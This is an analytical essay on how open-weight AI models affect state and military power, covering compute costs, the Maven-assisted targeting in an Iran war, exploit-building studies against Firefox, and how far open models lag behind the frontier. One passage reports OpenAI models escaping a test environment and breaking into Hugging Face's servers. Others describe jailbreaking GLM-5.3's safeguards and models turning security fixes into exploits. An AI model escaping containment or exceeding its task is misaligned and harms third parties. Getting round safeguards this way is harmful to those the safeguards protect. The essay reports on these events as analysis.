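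In the invasion model, the defender does not know where the attack will come, so it has to spread its troops evenly. Suppose there are ten possible points of attack, each side can fit at most one unit at each point, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If each side has one unit in total, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses a fifth of it, and gets 0.8 units through. With two units on each side, 1.2 get through. With four, 0.8 get through, and with five, none do, because the defender now has half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot fit more than one unit at any of them.

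The software model works in much the same way. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and fixes D. On average, the number the attacker can still use is

A × (N − D)/N

as long as neither side's effort exceeds N. Take a system with 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides. If each finds 10 flaws, the attacker ends up with 9 that the defender has missed. At 50 each it has 25. At 90 each it is down to 9 again, and at 100 it has none.

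Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. Two sides running the same open-weight model would probably find many of the same flaws, so open weights may help defenders more than a mixture of secret tools would. The formula also leaves out new flaws, but programmers add them all the time by writing new code. A defender gains a lasting advantage only if it finds most flaws faster than new ones appear.

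These results are encouraging for defenders, but small states may still be unsafe, because growth in compute protects a state only if it can find and fix nearly all its own flaws. Suppose a large state and a small one each run a system with 100 flaws, the large one has a hundred times the compute, and each fixes the flaws it finds in its own system. If the large state finds 50 flaws in each system, the small state finds half a flaw in each on average. The large state can then use nearly 50 flaws against the small one, which has about a one in four chance of having a flaw to use in return. If both double their compute, the large state fixes all its own flaws and has 99 to use against the small state, which has fixed one flaw and has none to use.

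*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant only if organizations invest in defence. Many have the money but spend it on other things.

In other kinds of conflict, growth may favour the attacker. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping a missile, ten missiles against ten interceptors leave an average of two that get through, and a hundred against a hundred leave twenty. To reverse this, a defender would need a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but called this "far from certain". In biology, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker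 model. A lead in compute might therefore not protect even the richest state from such an agent.

### Cheaper computing

A lead in compute may not last, partly because the equipment needed for a given ability quickly becomes affordable. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. OpenAI's o1, a closed model from December 2024, scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. By July 2025, LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% with only 32 billion weights. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

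As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on open-weight models included no newer measurement of this. K3 would need 49 gaming cards just to hold its weights, but that does not refute the finding, which was about small models catching up with older large ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI's researchers still expected smaller and cheaper models to quickly match the frontier models of the day. The finding probably still holds broadly, but the 6-to-12-month figure is well over a year old.

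The price of a given ability also falls over time, but the newest models can cost more than the ones they replace. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), however, lists Kimi K3 at $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4 for Moonshot's earlier K2.7. Other prices in Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) range from $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 to $50 for the closed model Claude Fable.

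People who cannot buy the chips can rent them. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 for $64 an hour on 32 Nvidia H100s, an older type of chip that vLLM's instructions for K3 did not cover. The model was ready eleven minutes after the software started. At that price, a day costs about $1,500 and a year about $560,000, which a very small country or a well-funded rebel group could afford. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, proposes a method that may be cheaper, keeping the weights in the ordinary memory of second-hand servers, but does not test it.

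Renting chips to run a copied model brings back some of the dependence on suppliers that free copying removed. The owner of the chips can end the contract when a war starts, and governments can restrict who may buy or rent chips.

Cheaper compute also spreads abilities that need little of it, without narrowing the gap between rivals where the outcome depends on who has more. When the price halves, an attack that took $1,000 of compute costs $500, so more people can afford it. But a state with a hundred times its rival's budget can still buy a hundred times as many chips, so the ratio in the contest formula stays the same.

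### Who has the chips

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google owned around a quarter of this and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI, which rents most of its chips, used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, about 53,000 times as many as Hyperstack needed to run K3. But the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's working total for their frontier AI, which left a great deal available to everyone else.

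The world's compute may become more concentrated. In a deliberately simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, which would give them about 80% within five years. Figures from later in 2026 also suggest that their share is rising. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of new chips sold worldwide was growing about 2.5 times a year. But spending is not the same as computing power, and growth this fast could easily stall because spending is already enormous. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

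The models are growing too. Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI ranked as the most capable open-weight model in May 2026, had one trillion weights. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports 2.8 trillion for K3 and 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's largest model. If the best open-weight models keep growing like this, the smallest machine that can run one will need to be larger, unless chips gain memory just as fast.

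Demand for inference also seems to be outrunning supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the output the world's chips could produce was growing 3.4 times a year and that demand was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is rough, since it rests largely on token counts that mix small and large models. Epoch AI later found that capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6 times in a year, which is faster than the May estimate but still less than half the growth in demand. The price of renting chips rose by around 30% between the start of 2026 and May.

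A higher price can leave a small buyer with too little computing power to run a good model, even though a change in price does not by itself alter the ratio between what rich and poor buyers can get. Large buyers also reserve capacity in bulk. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. In a shortage, a small state might be able to afford a few hundred chips but find none for sale.

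Centralization between states depends on where computing capacity is located as well as who owns it. All five leading developers are American. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A single site is a poor guide to a whole country, but the gap is wide. K3 is a Chinese model, yet Google could almost certainly run far more copies of it than Moonshot can. The need for compute therefore strengthens centralization between states wherever war rewards large numbers of copies, and it favours the countries with the most chips, whichever country publishes the weights. It protects those countries much less against small attackers who need to succeed only once.

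Within a state, the need for compute also favours the few who have access to data centres. A citizen with a gaming graphics card can run a useful small model, but running millions of copies of a large one takes a data centre. In the United States, those with that access are usually companies, so a government that wants the copies has to buy them, rent them or take them. Early modern rulers who needed money had to negotiate with parliaments that represented at least some taxpayers, whereas a ruler who needs compute may have to negotiate with only a few firms. Their bargain could leave out everyone else.

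## Models that supply the skills needed to use them

Armies that used muskets and cannons relied on sergeants, engineers and staff officers to train recruits and plan sieges, and few governments could afford to train these specialists and keep them all year. Printed manuals helped a little. Jacob de Gheyn's drill book of 1607 showed each step of loading and firing in pictures, but a recruit could not ask it what he was doing wrong. AI models can answer such questions, and they can also write software and draft plans. Anyone who downloads a model's weights therefore also gets some of the skills needed to use it.

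### Money and organization

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that an army's ability to adopt a new way of fighting depends on money and organizational capacity. The money needed depends on the price per unit and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. Organizational capacity is the ability to retrain people, rewrite procedures and take jobs and budgets away from those who did things the old way. Horowitz expects to find more of it in organizations that experiment, define their task broadly and are still young.

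Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and a lot of reorganization. A navy that could afford the ship still had to learn to launch, land and rearm dozens of aircraft on a moving deck, and few ever did. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required less reorganization. Suicide bombing cost almost nothing, yet the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, which Horowitz attributes to their long-settled ways of working. In his theory, innovations that are expensive but easy to absorb help states that are already rich, while cheap but disruptive ones help whoever can reorganize fastest, which may be a small state or a new rebel group.

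Gunpowder favored large states because they could pay for fortresses, ships and powder, and had the drilled regiments, gunners, supply clerks and tax collectors to use them. The table sorts the modern equivalents by what a model can do about each.

| Complement | Money or organization | What a model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Organization | Write and repair it |
| Analysis of intelligence | Organization | Do much of the reading and sorting |
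| Plans and supply schedules | Organization | Draft them |
| Instruction | Organization | Teach individuals at any hour |
| Practice as a unit | Organization | Explain the drill, but soldiers have to do it |
| New procedures and posts | Organization | Propose them, but someone has to order them |
| Chips and electricity | Money | Use them sparingly |
| Aircraft and munitions | Money | Help design them |
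| Territory | Neither | Nothing directly |
| Consent of soldiers and taxpayers | Neither | Argue for it |

Most of what a model can supply is organizational skill, so open weights should help most where an army has equipment or money but lacks skilled people. But they don't supply every ability an organization needs. A platoon that has only read a model's explanation of how to cross a river under fire will probably do it badly, and the directors of two intelligence offices may still refuse a merger that a model proposes.

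Territory and consent fall outside both of Horowitz's headings. A model can't give a landlocked country a port. Soldiers may refuse to fight a war they think is unjust, which matters at least until robots can take their place.

### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argued that AI would make people more important in war. In their account, machine learning makes prediction easier. Prediction here means using available information to estimate something unknown, such as whether a blurred shape in a photograph is a missile launcher. A prediction is only useful together with good data and clear judgment about what matters, such as whether destroying the launcher is worth the risk to the family next door. When prediction gets easier, armies use more of it, so data and judgment become more valuable.

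Correcting errors in a list of military targets becomes more valuable when an army uses AI to strike more of them. Suppose 1% of the entries are wrong. An army that strikes ten targets a day makes one mistake every ten days, and halving the error rate would prevent one mistake every twenty days. If the army uses AI to strike a thousand targets a day, it makes ten mistakes a day, and halving the error rate would prevent five of them, which makes the correction a hundred times more valuable.

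Goldfarb and Lindsay add that good data and clear judgment are often missing in war, so they expect military AI to bring uncertainty, friction and controversy. If they are right, a free model is most useful to armies that already have satellites, well-kept records and experienced commanders. These are mostly the armies of large states.

Their argument was about prediction, and an agent of 2026 does much more than predict. Given a goal, it chooses a series of steps, carries them out, checks the results and tries something else when a step fails, sometimes for days. Agents can now exercise a good deal of judgment about means, as a staff officer does when he drops a bad plan and starts on a better one. An agent can also recommend ends, such as what a war should be for, but the government that accepts the recommendation is still responsible for the choice.

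Agents also weaken the point about data, because they can search for missing information that a person would otherwise have to enter. But they cannot get images of a place that no satellite or drone has passed over, and they may be unable to access a database that nobody has connected.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. Senior officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) said that Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan describes Anthropic's closed model Claude as providing an additional reasoning layer.

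American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said AI had cut tasks from hours or days to seconds. Another commander said intelligence about threats now reached pilots in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes. These are the armed forces' own accounts of their success, but the number of strikes alone suggests that targeting staff were no longer much of a bottleneck.

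However, those strikes also required aircraft, missiles, bases and satellites. If Iran had downloaded an equally good model that night, it still could not have hit a thousand American targets by the next evening. In this kind of war, a model helps most if its owner already has a large stock of weapons ready to use.

One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. American records listed the building as a naval facility. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts are higher.

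The Los Angeles Times traced the mistake to 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An analyst noticed changes at the site that year and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

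The correct information was not hard to find. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that a fair amount of public information showed a school there and satellite images revealed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who never compared new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the listing.

Checking the targets need not have taken much labor. Spending one person-hour on each of the first thousand targets would take 1,000 hours, which 42 people working around the clock could finish in a day. They could also have done much of it before the war, since this building had been on file for years. According to ProPublica, the Pentagon had assigned about 200 people to reducing civilian harm under a 2022 plan. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, but it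 is unclear whether anyone requested it for this campaign.

### Who or what was at fault

In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review of the strike, citing officials involved in it. According to Erfan's summary of that story in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), the investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that by November the company had made civilian protection part of its sales pitch.

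The Pentagon had not released the official findings by 26 November. Egypt Independent reported that CENTCOM had received them in April and that an official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures going back years. On 13 July, members of Congress demanded their release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed another Bloomberg story, which said that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that nothing would be released before the 3 November elections.

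So far, the case that AI caused the strike is weak. The wrong entry was older than Maven's role in the war, and human reviewers had repeatedly missed it. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites earlier disasters in Afghanistan, including a 2015 strike that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's early use in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose after the system arrived and found no evidence that the system had reduced it. That is some reason for concern, but it does not prove that Maven caused the rise.

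The evidence for Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim about data is much stronger. Maven let the armed forces act on their records far faster than anyone corrected them, and the richest military in the world had not connected its own databases. This was a failure of organizational capacity, which Horowitz treats as separate from money. A capable agent could probably write software to connect two databases quickly, but someone with authority over both has to ask for it.

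An agent could also have caught the mistake. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag doubtful targets for a person to review. Predictions that take little effort to make would then improve the data, which Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument doesn't account for. But Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

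Their claim about judgment also holds up well if it refers to ends. Maven could produce targets quickly, but hitting them did not end the war. Cooper said the United States achieved its military objectives in under forty days. Yet in late November, O'Connor reports, Iran was still striking American forces and oil tankers, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. The first day's strikes had hit Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son now led the country. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

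### Attacking software and defending it

Breaking into computers takes hardly any munitions or territory, so it is a better test of what happens when a model supplies the skill. In June 2026 Anthropic said that attacks based on newly published security fixes used to be held back by a scarcity of expertise in reverse engineering, the work of figuring out how a program functions. Its closed model Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also produced 8 attacks that took full control of Windows, working from 21 fixes without source code.

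Epoch AI's October study of attacks on Firefox, which has 200 million users, tested whether an open-weight model could do similar work for someone with little money or experience. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack.

The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack was a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The model diagnosed crashes and abandoned approaches that weren't working. An army or a criminal gang used to need experts to make such judgments about methods.

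No provider's system blocked Epoch AI's work, although the researchers described it to the model as a security exercise. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, but their finding is consistent with Epoch AI's.

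The cost of about $1,000 per version leaves out most of what Ament and colleagues spent on the Firefox work. Including early tests and the construction of a realistic offline environment, the total was more than $100,000, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. A newcomer would have to pay for some of this preparation and know how to do it, so the experiment is clearer evidence that the model can replace an expert at writing attacks than that a complete novice could succeed. A similar sum spent on Google Chrome produced no working attack, though the researchers don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better models.

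The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate flaw that nobody had published. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla, the organization behind Firefox, fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The researchers make no claim about whether open weights help attackers more than defenders overall. To run a campaign, a spy agency with a working attack still has to get the right person to visit the page and then find something useful in what it steals.

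People have begun to use open models in real attacks. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

Defenders can use the same skill. Axios reports that Z.ai, on a disclosure site launched in August, credited its GLM models with finding more than 2,400 security flaws. Trusted organizations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000. The clearest case of an open-weight model helping in an emergency came from Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment while OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack with their usual refusals weakened. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the models broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and that Hugging Face shut them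 out two days later without knowing whose they were.

Hugging Face's staff then tried to study the attack with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. So they used GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, to go through about 17,000 event logs, according to PromptArmor's *How OpenAI hacked Hugging Face*. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, said in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026).

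He has an interest in saying so, since his company's business depends on open models, but his point about permission is strong. A foreign company's safeguards could also block a small country under attack from examining some of the evidence. Still, the model only helped Hugging Face understand a break-in that had already happened. The company also had engineers who had kept the right logs and knew what to ask, and a hospital without such engineers could have got much less out of the same model.

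The break-in also supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument about ends. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' skill and had not asked them to attack another company. Because the models were very good at finding ways to achieve their goals, a poorly controlled test did far more damage than it would have with weaker models.

### When planning is free

Maven did most for a country that already had a huge arsenal, while the Firefox attacks needed little beyond the model and some compute. The difference comes from how much physical work each task involves. Suppose an operation costs $1 million, of which $800,000 pays for skilled planning and $200,000 for physical work such as moving trucks and firing missiles. If a model does all the planning for nothing, the operation still costs $200,000. It has become five times cheaper, and a better planner cannot make it cheaper still while the physical work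 stays the same. If planning makes up a share p of the cost, then free planning makes the operation cheaper by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − p)

The table also shows the effect of a model that makes planning ten times cheaper instead of free.

| Planning as a share of cost | Planning ten times cheaper | Planning free |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times cheaper | 1.25 times cheaper |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
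| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

An air campaign probably belongs near the top of this table and an attack on a browser near the bottom. This is why open weights can transform hacking but make much less difference to who can carry out a bombing campaign.

Who gains depends on what each side lacked before. Suppose a large state has $1 billion to spend on such operations and a small one has $100 million. If both can hire all the planners they need, the large state can run 1,000 operations and the small one 100. If planning becomes free, the large state can run 5,000 and the small one 500, so the ratio between them is still ten to one.

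Now suppose the small state has the money but can find planners for only 20 operations, which leaves it behind by fifty to one. Free planning from the model makes up for the lack of planners and reduces the gap to ten to one, which remains because the state has less money than its rival. If military strength is proportional to the number of operations, the contest formula puts the small state's chance of winning at 2% without the model and 9% with it.

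Rich states with inexperienced forces fit this description, and some already get such help from the United States. The Washington Institute mentions reports that CENTCOM used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia develop targets against the Houthis in Yemen. An open-weight model could supply part of that help without American approval, but the Saudis would still need their own data and a way to check it.

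The same change can hurt a state that relies on skill to make up for having less money. Suppose a small state can plan all 100 operations it can afford, while its large neighbour has money for 1,000 but planners for only 200. The small state is outnumbered only two to one and has a 33% chance of winning. When a free model gives both sides all the planning they can use, the gap widens to ten to one and the small state's chance falls to 9%.

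The calculation may be wrong to assume that better planning leaves the physical work unchanged. If a good plan halves the number of missiles needed, the million-dollar operation costs $100,000 instead of $200,000. But if every army can plan for free, they may all want more missiles, which would push up the price. Planning is also never quite free, since someone has to pay for the chips.

Between states, models that supply skill weaken centralization where skill was the main obstacle, as in attacking software. Where munitions and equipment decide the outcome, the models preserve the richer state's lead or even enlarge it. Within a state, rebels gain staff work that only a government could once organize, and they may need little else to disrupt computer systems. But a ruler also needs fewer engineers and planners, so they have less power to object by withholding their skill. The government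 still owns nearly all the heavy weapons, so the change probably favours the ruler in an armed struggle.

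## Rapid progress and the lag behind the frontier

Rulers who came late to gunpowder had time to catch up. Nearly two centuries passed between the English guns at Crécy and the new fortresses that could withstand cannon, and the British army used much the same musket from the 1720s to the 1830s. A government could spend ten years buying guns and drilling troops and still end up with weapons about as good as its neighbours'. Even the Dreadnought was worth copying, though German shipyards needed three to five years to do it.

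AI models improve so quickly that an army that spends a year building its systems around one open-weight model will finish with a much weaker model than the newest free download. It can swap in the newer model far more easily than it could replace a fleet, but even the newest open-weight model is usually behind the frontier.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. Epoch AI's previous estimate of the lag, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

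The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and it counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's score to be higher outright, the estimated lag rose to six months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides a newer figure based on a different index. It measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open-weight model.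 A lag measured on release day is therefore shorter than the average lag an army faces. Other leading open-weight models were between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) behind when they were released.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models in two ways. On 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack step by step, it got only as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. In 2025, its internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months.

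In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the newer GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill. Its 6-7 month lag looks longer than AISI's figure, but the two used different tests, so the difference does not prove that the lag grew over the summer.

Public tests probably make open-weight models look better than they are. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions like those in a well-known test, which raises its score more than its ability. A 2026 comparison of 17 tests found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, based on nine tests, including two whose questions developers had not seen.

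The same difference appears within a single model's results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on the public science test GPQA Diamond, slightly above the 90.9% of the closed model Claude Opus 4.8. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The contrast is partly because nearly every good model now does well on GPQA Diamond, which leaves little room for a gap. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and first checked that it could reproduce some of the developer's published results, which makes it less likely that a badly configured server lowered the model's score.

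| Who measured it | Tests | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | Best on each day | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | Nine tests, two with unseen questions | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General abilities | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
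| Barry | Index of hacking skill | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The lag behind the real frontier is probably longer than any of these figures, because leading developers do not always release their best models. Anthropic, for example, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organizations. If a developer uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and open-weight models take another four months to match it, the developer has a seven-month lead over open-weight models. An army that gets the model at the start of that period has the same lead. Makers of open-weight models may also have better unreleased models, but these do not help a foreign army that can only download what is published.

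### How large a lead is a few months?

How much weaker an open-weight model is than the frontier depends on both its lag in months and how fast the frontier moves. A common way to measure progress is by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

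If this length doubles every d months and open-weight models are l months behind, then an open-weight model today can do what the frontier could do l months ago. Since then the frontier has doubled l/d times, so it can now handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

2^(l/d)

Security researchers at Lyptus Research used 291 hacking tasks, with the help of ten professional experts, to measure how quickly AI models were improving and how far open models lagged behind the frontier. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the length of task that models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were also about 5.7 months behind. Frontier models could therefore handle tasks about twice as long as open models could. If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks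 about four times as long.

| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times longer | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 9 months | 2.2 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

So a follower can shorten its lag and still lose ground. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 8 months as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026. At the lags AISI measured, the frontier's tasks were 1.7 to 2.4 times longer than the followers' in 2025 and 1.8 to 2.8 times longer in mid-2026. The lag fell by about a third, but the lead in task length grew slightly. The comparison is rough because the two doubling times describe overlapping periods and some of the change may come from better measurement. But two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and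 GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software tasks. It puts the lag at 4.4 months and estimates that frontier models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. These figures correspond to frontier task length doubling every 5.5 months. Mozilla also estimates that task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla has long campaigned for open technology, and a short trend is weak evidence for such a forecast, but the trend is a reason not to assume that the lead must grow.

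A factor of two in task length can decide whether an attack works at all. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google Chrome. K3 made some progress on many of the flaws but never achieved an attacker's ultimate aim of running any program they choose on the victim's machine. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 on average. Raschka puts K3 only 95 days behind the frontier on general abilities.

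In a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the strongest closed models had finished it in six or seven. The network had no defenders, so these figures would probably be lower against a real company.

The gap also varies by skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 had beaten the leading American models at front-end web programming a week before those results. An army that relied on a general score could badly misjudge the one ability it needed.

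The contest formula can give a rough estimate of the advantage from such a lead. If strength were proportional to the length of task a model can do, and the sides were otherwise equal, a leader whose model could do tasks twice as long would have a 67% chance of winning. If its model could do tasks eight times as long, the chance would be 89%. Nobody has shown that strength is proportional to task length, and the ability to do longer tasks may not help at all with steering a truck or sorting supply requests.

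### What followers get for free

Although the leader stays ahead, each ability soon becomes available to everyone. Fasano and colleagues wrote in late September that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, five months after Anthropic had announced the first model able to do so. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the test in which K3 had scored 32%. That is close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but well below the 78% scored by Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.

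The abilities can also become cheap. On hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 per task for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later.

Whether a lead at the frontier matters more than what free models can do depends on the target. A hospital that never updates its software gets no harder to attack as frontier models improve, so once a free model can break in, a state with a better model has little advantage against it. But a bank that uses frontier models to find and fix its flaws every month gets harder to break into as those models improve, and an attacker with open weights may never catch up. Rapid progress therefore lets weak attackers break into more of the organizations that don't update their defenses, though it protects some of those that do.

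### Using the lead before it runs out

A leader's conversion time is how long it needs to turn a new ability into a gain that lasts after its rivals have the same ability. Being first benefits the leader only if the conversion time is shorter than the lag plus any months of private use before release. Otherwise, rivals get the ability before the leader has gained much from it.

A five-month lead is easily long enough for espionage. GLM-5.3's fastest attack on Firefox took only 12 hours. Even if a spy agency needed two weeks to choose a target, break in and copy the files, it could carry out about ten such operations in a row during that lead. The victim can later download an equally good model and use it to find and fix the flaw, but the agency will still have the information it stole. Hidden access to a network is less likely to last, because the victim may use the same model to find it.

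Defence is slower because someone has to write a fix for each flaw and every user has to install it. The organizations with early access to Mythos Preview had a five-month head start only in finding flaws. WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had not installed a fix released two months earlier. A cloud company that updates all its own machines can use a lead to secure them within days, but a ministry with twenty-year-old computers may take longer than any likely lag behind the frontier. The benefit therefore goes to states with good administrators, much as it did with earlier military technologies.

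Weapons procurement fails the test by a wide margin. The J-20, for example, took China about twenty years. Even if a frontier model could design a better missile in a week, testing it, building the factory and training the crews might take five years. A rival that got an equally good model six months later could start its own programme then. With similar factories and budgets, the leader would wait five years for its missile and get it six months before the rival. Any large difference in factories or budgets would matter far more than those six months. The leader would have newer models throughout and could keep improving the design, but each major change would require repeating some of the tests.

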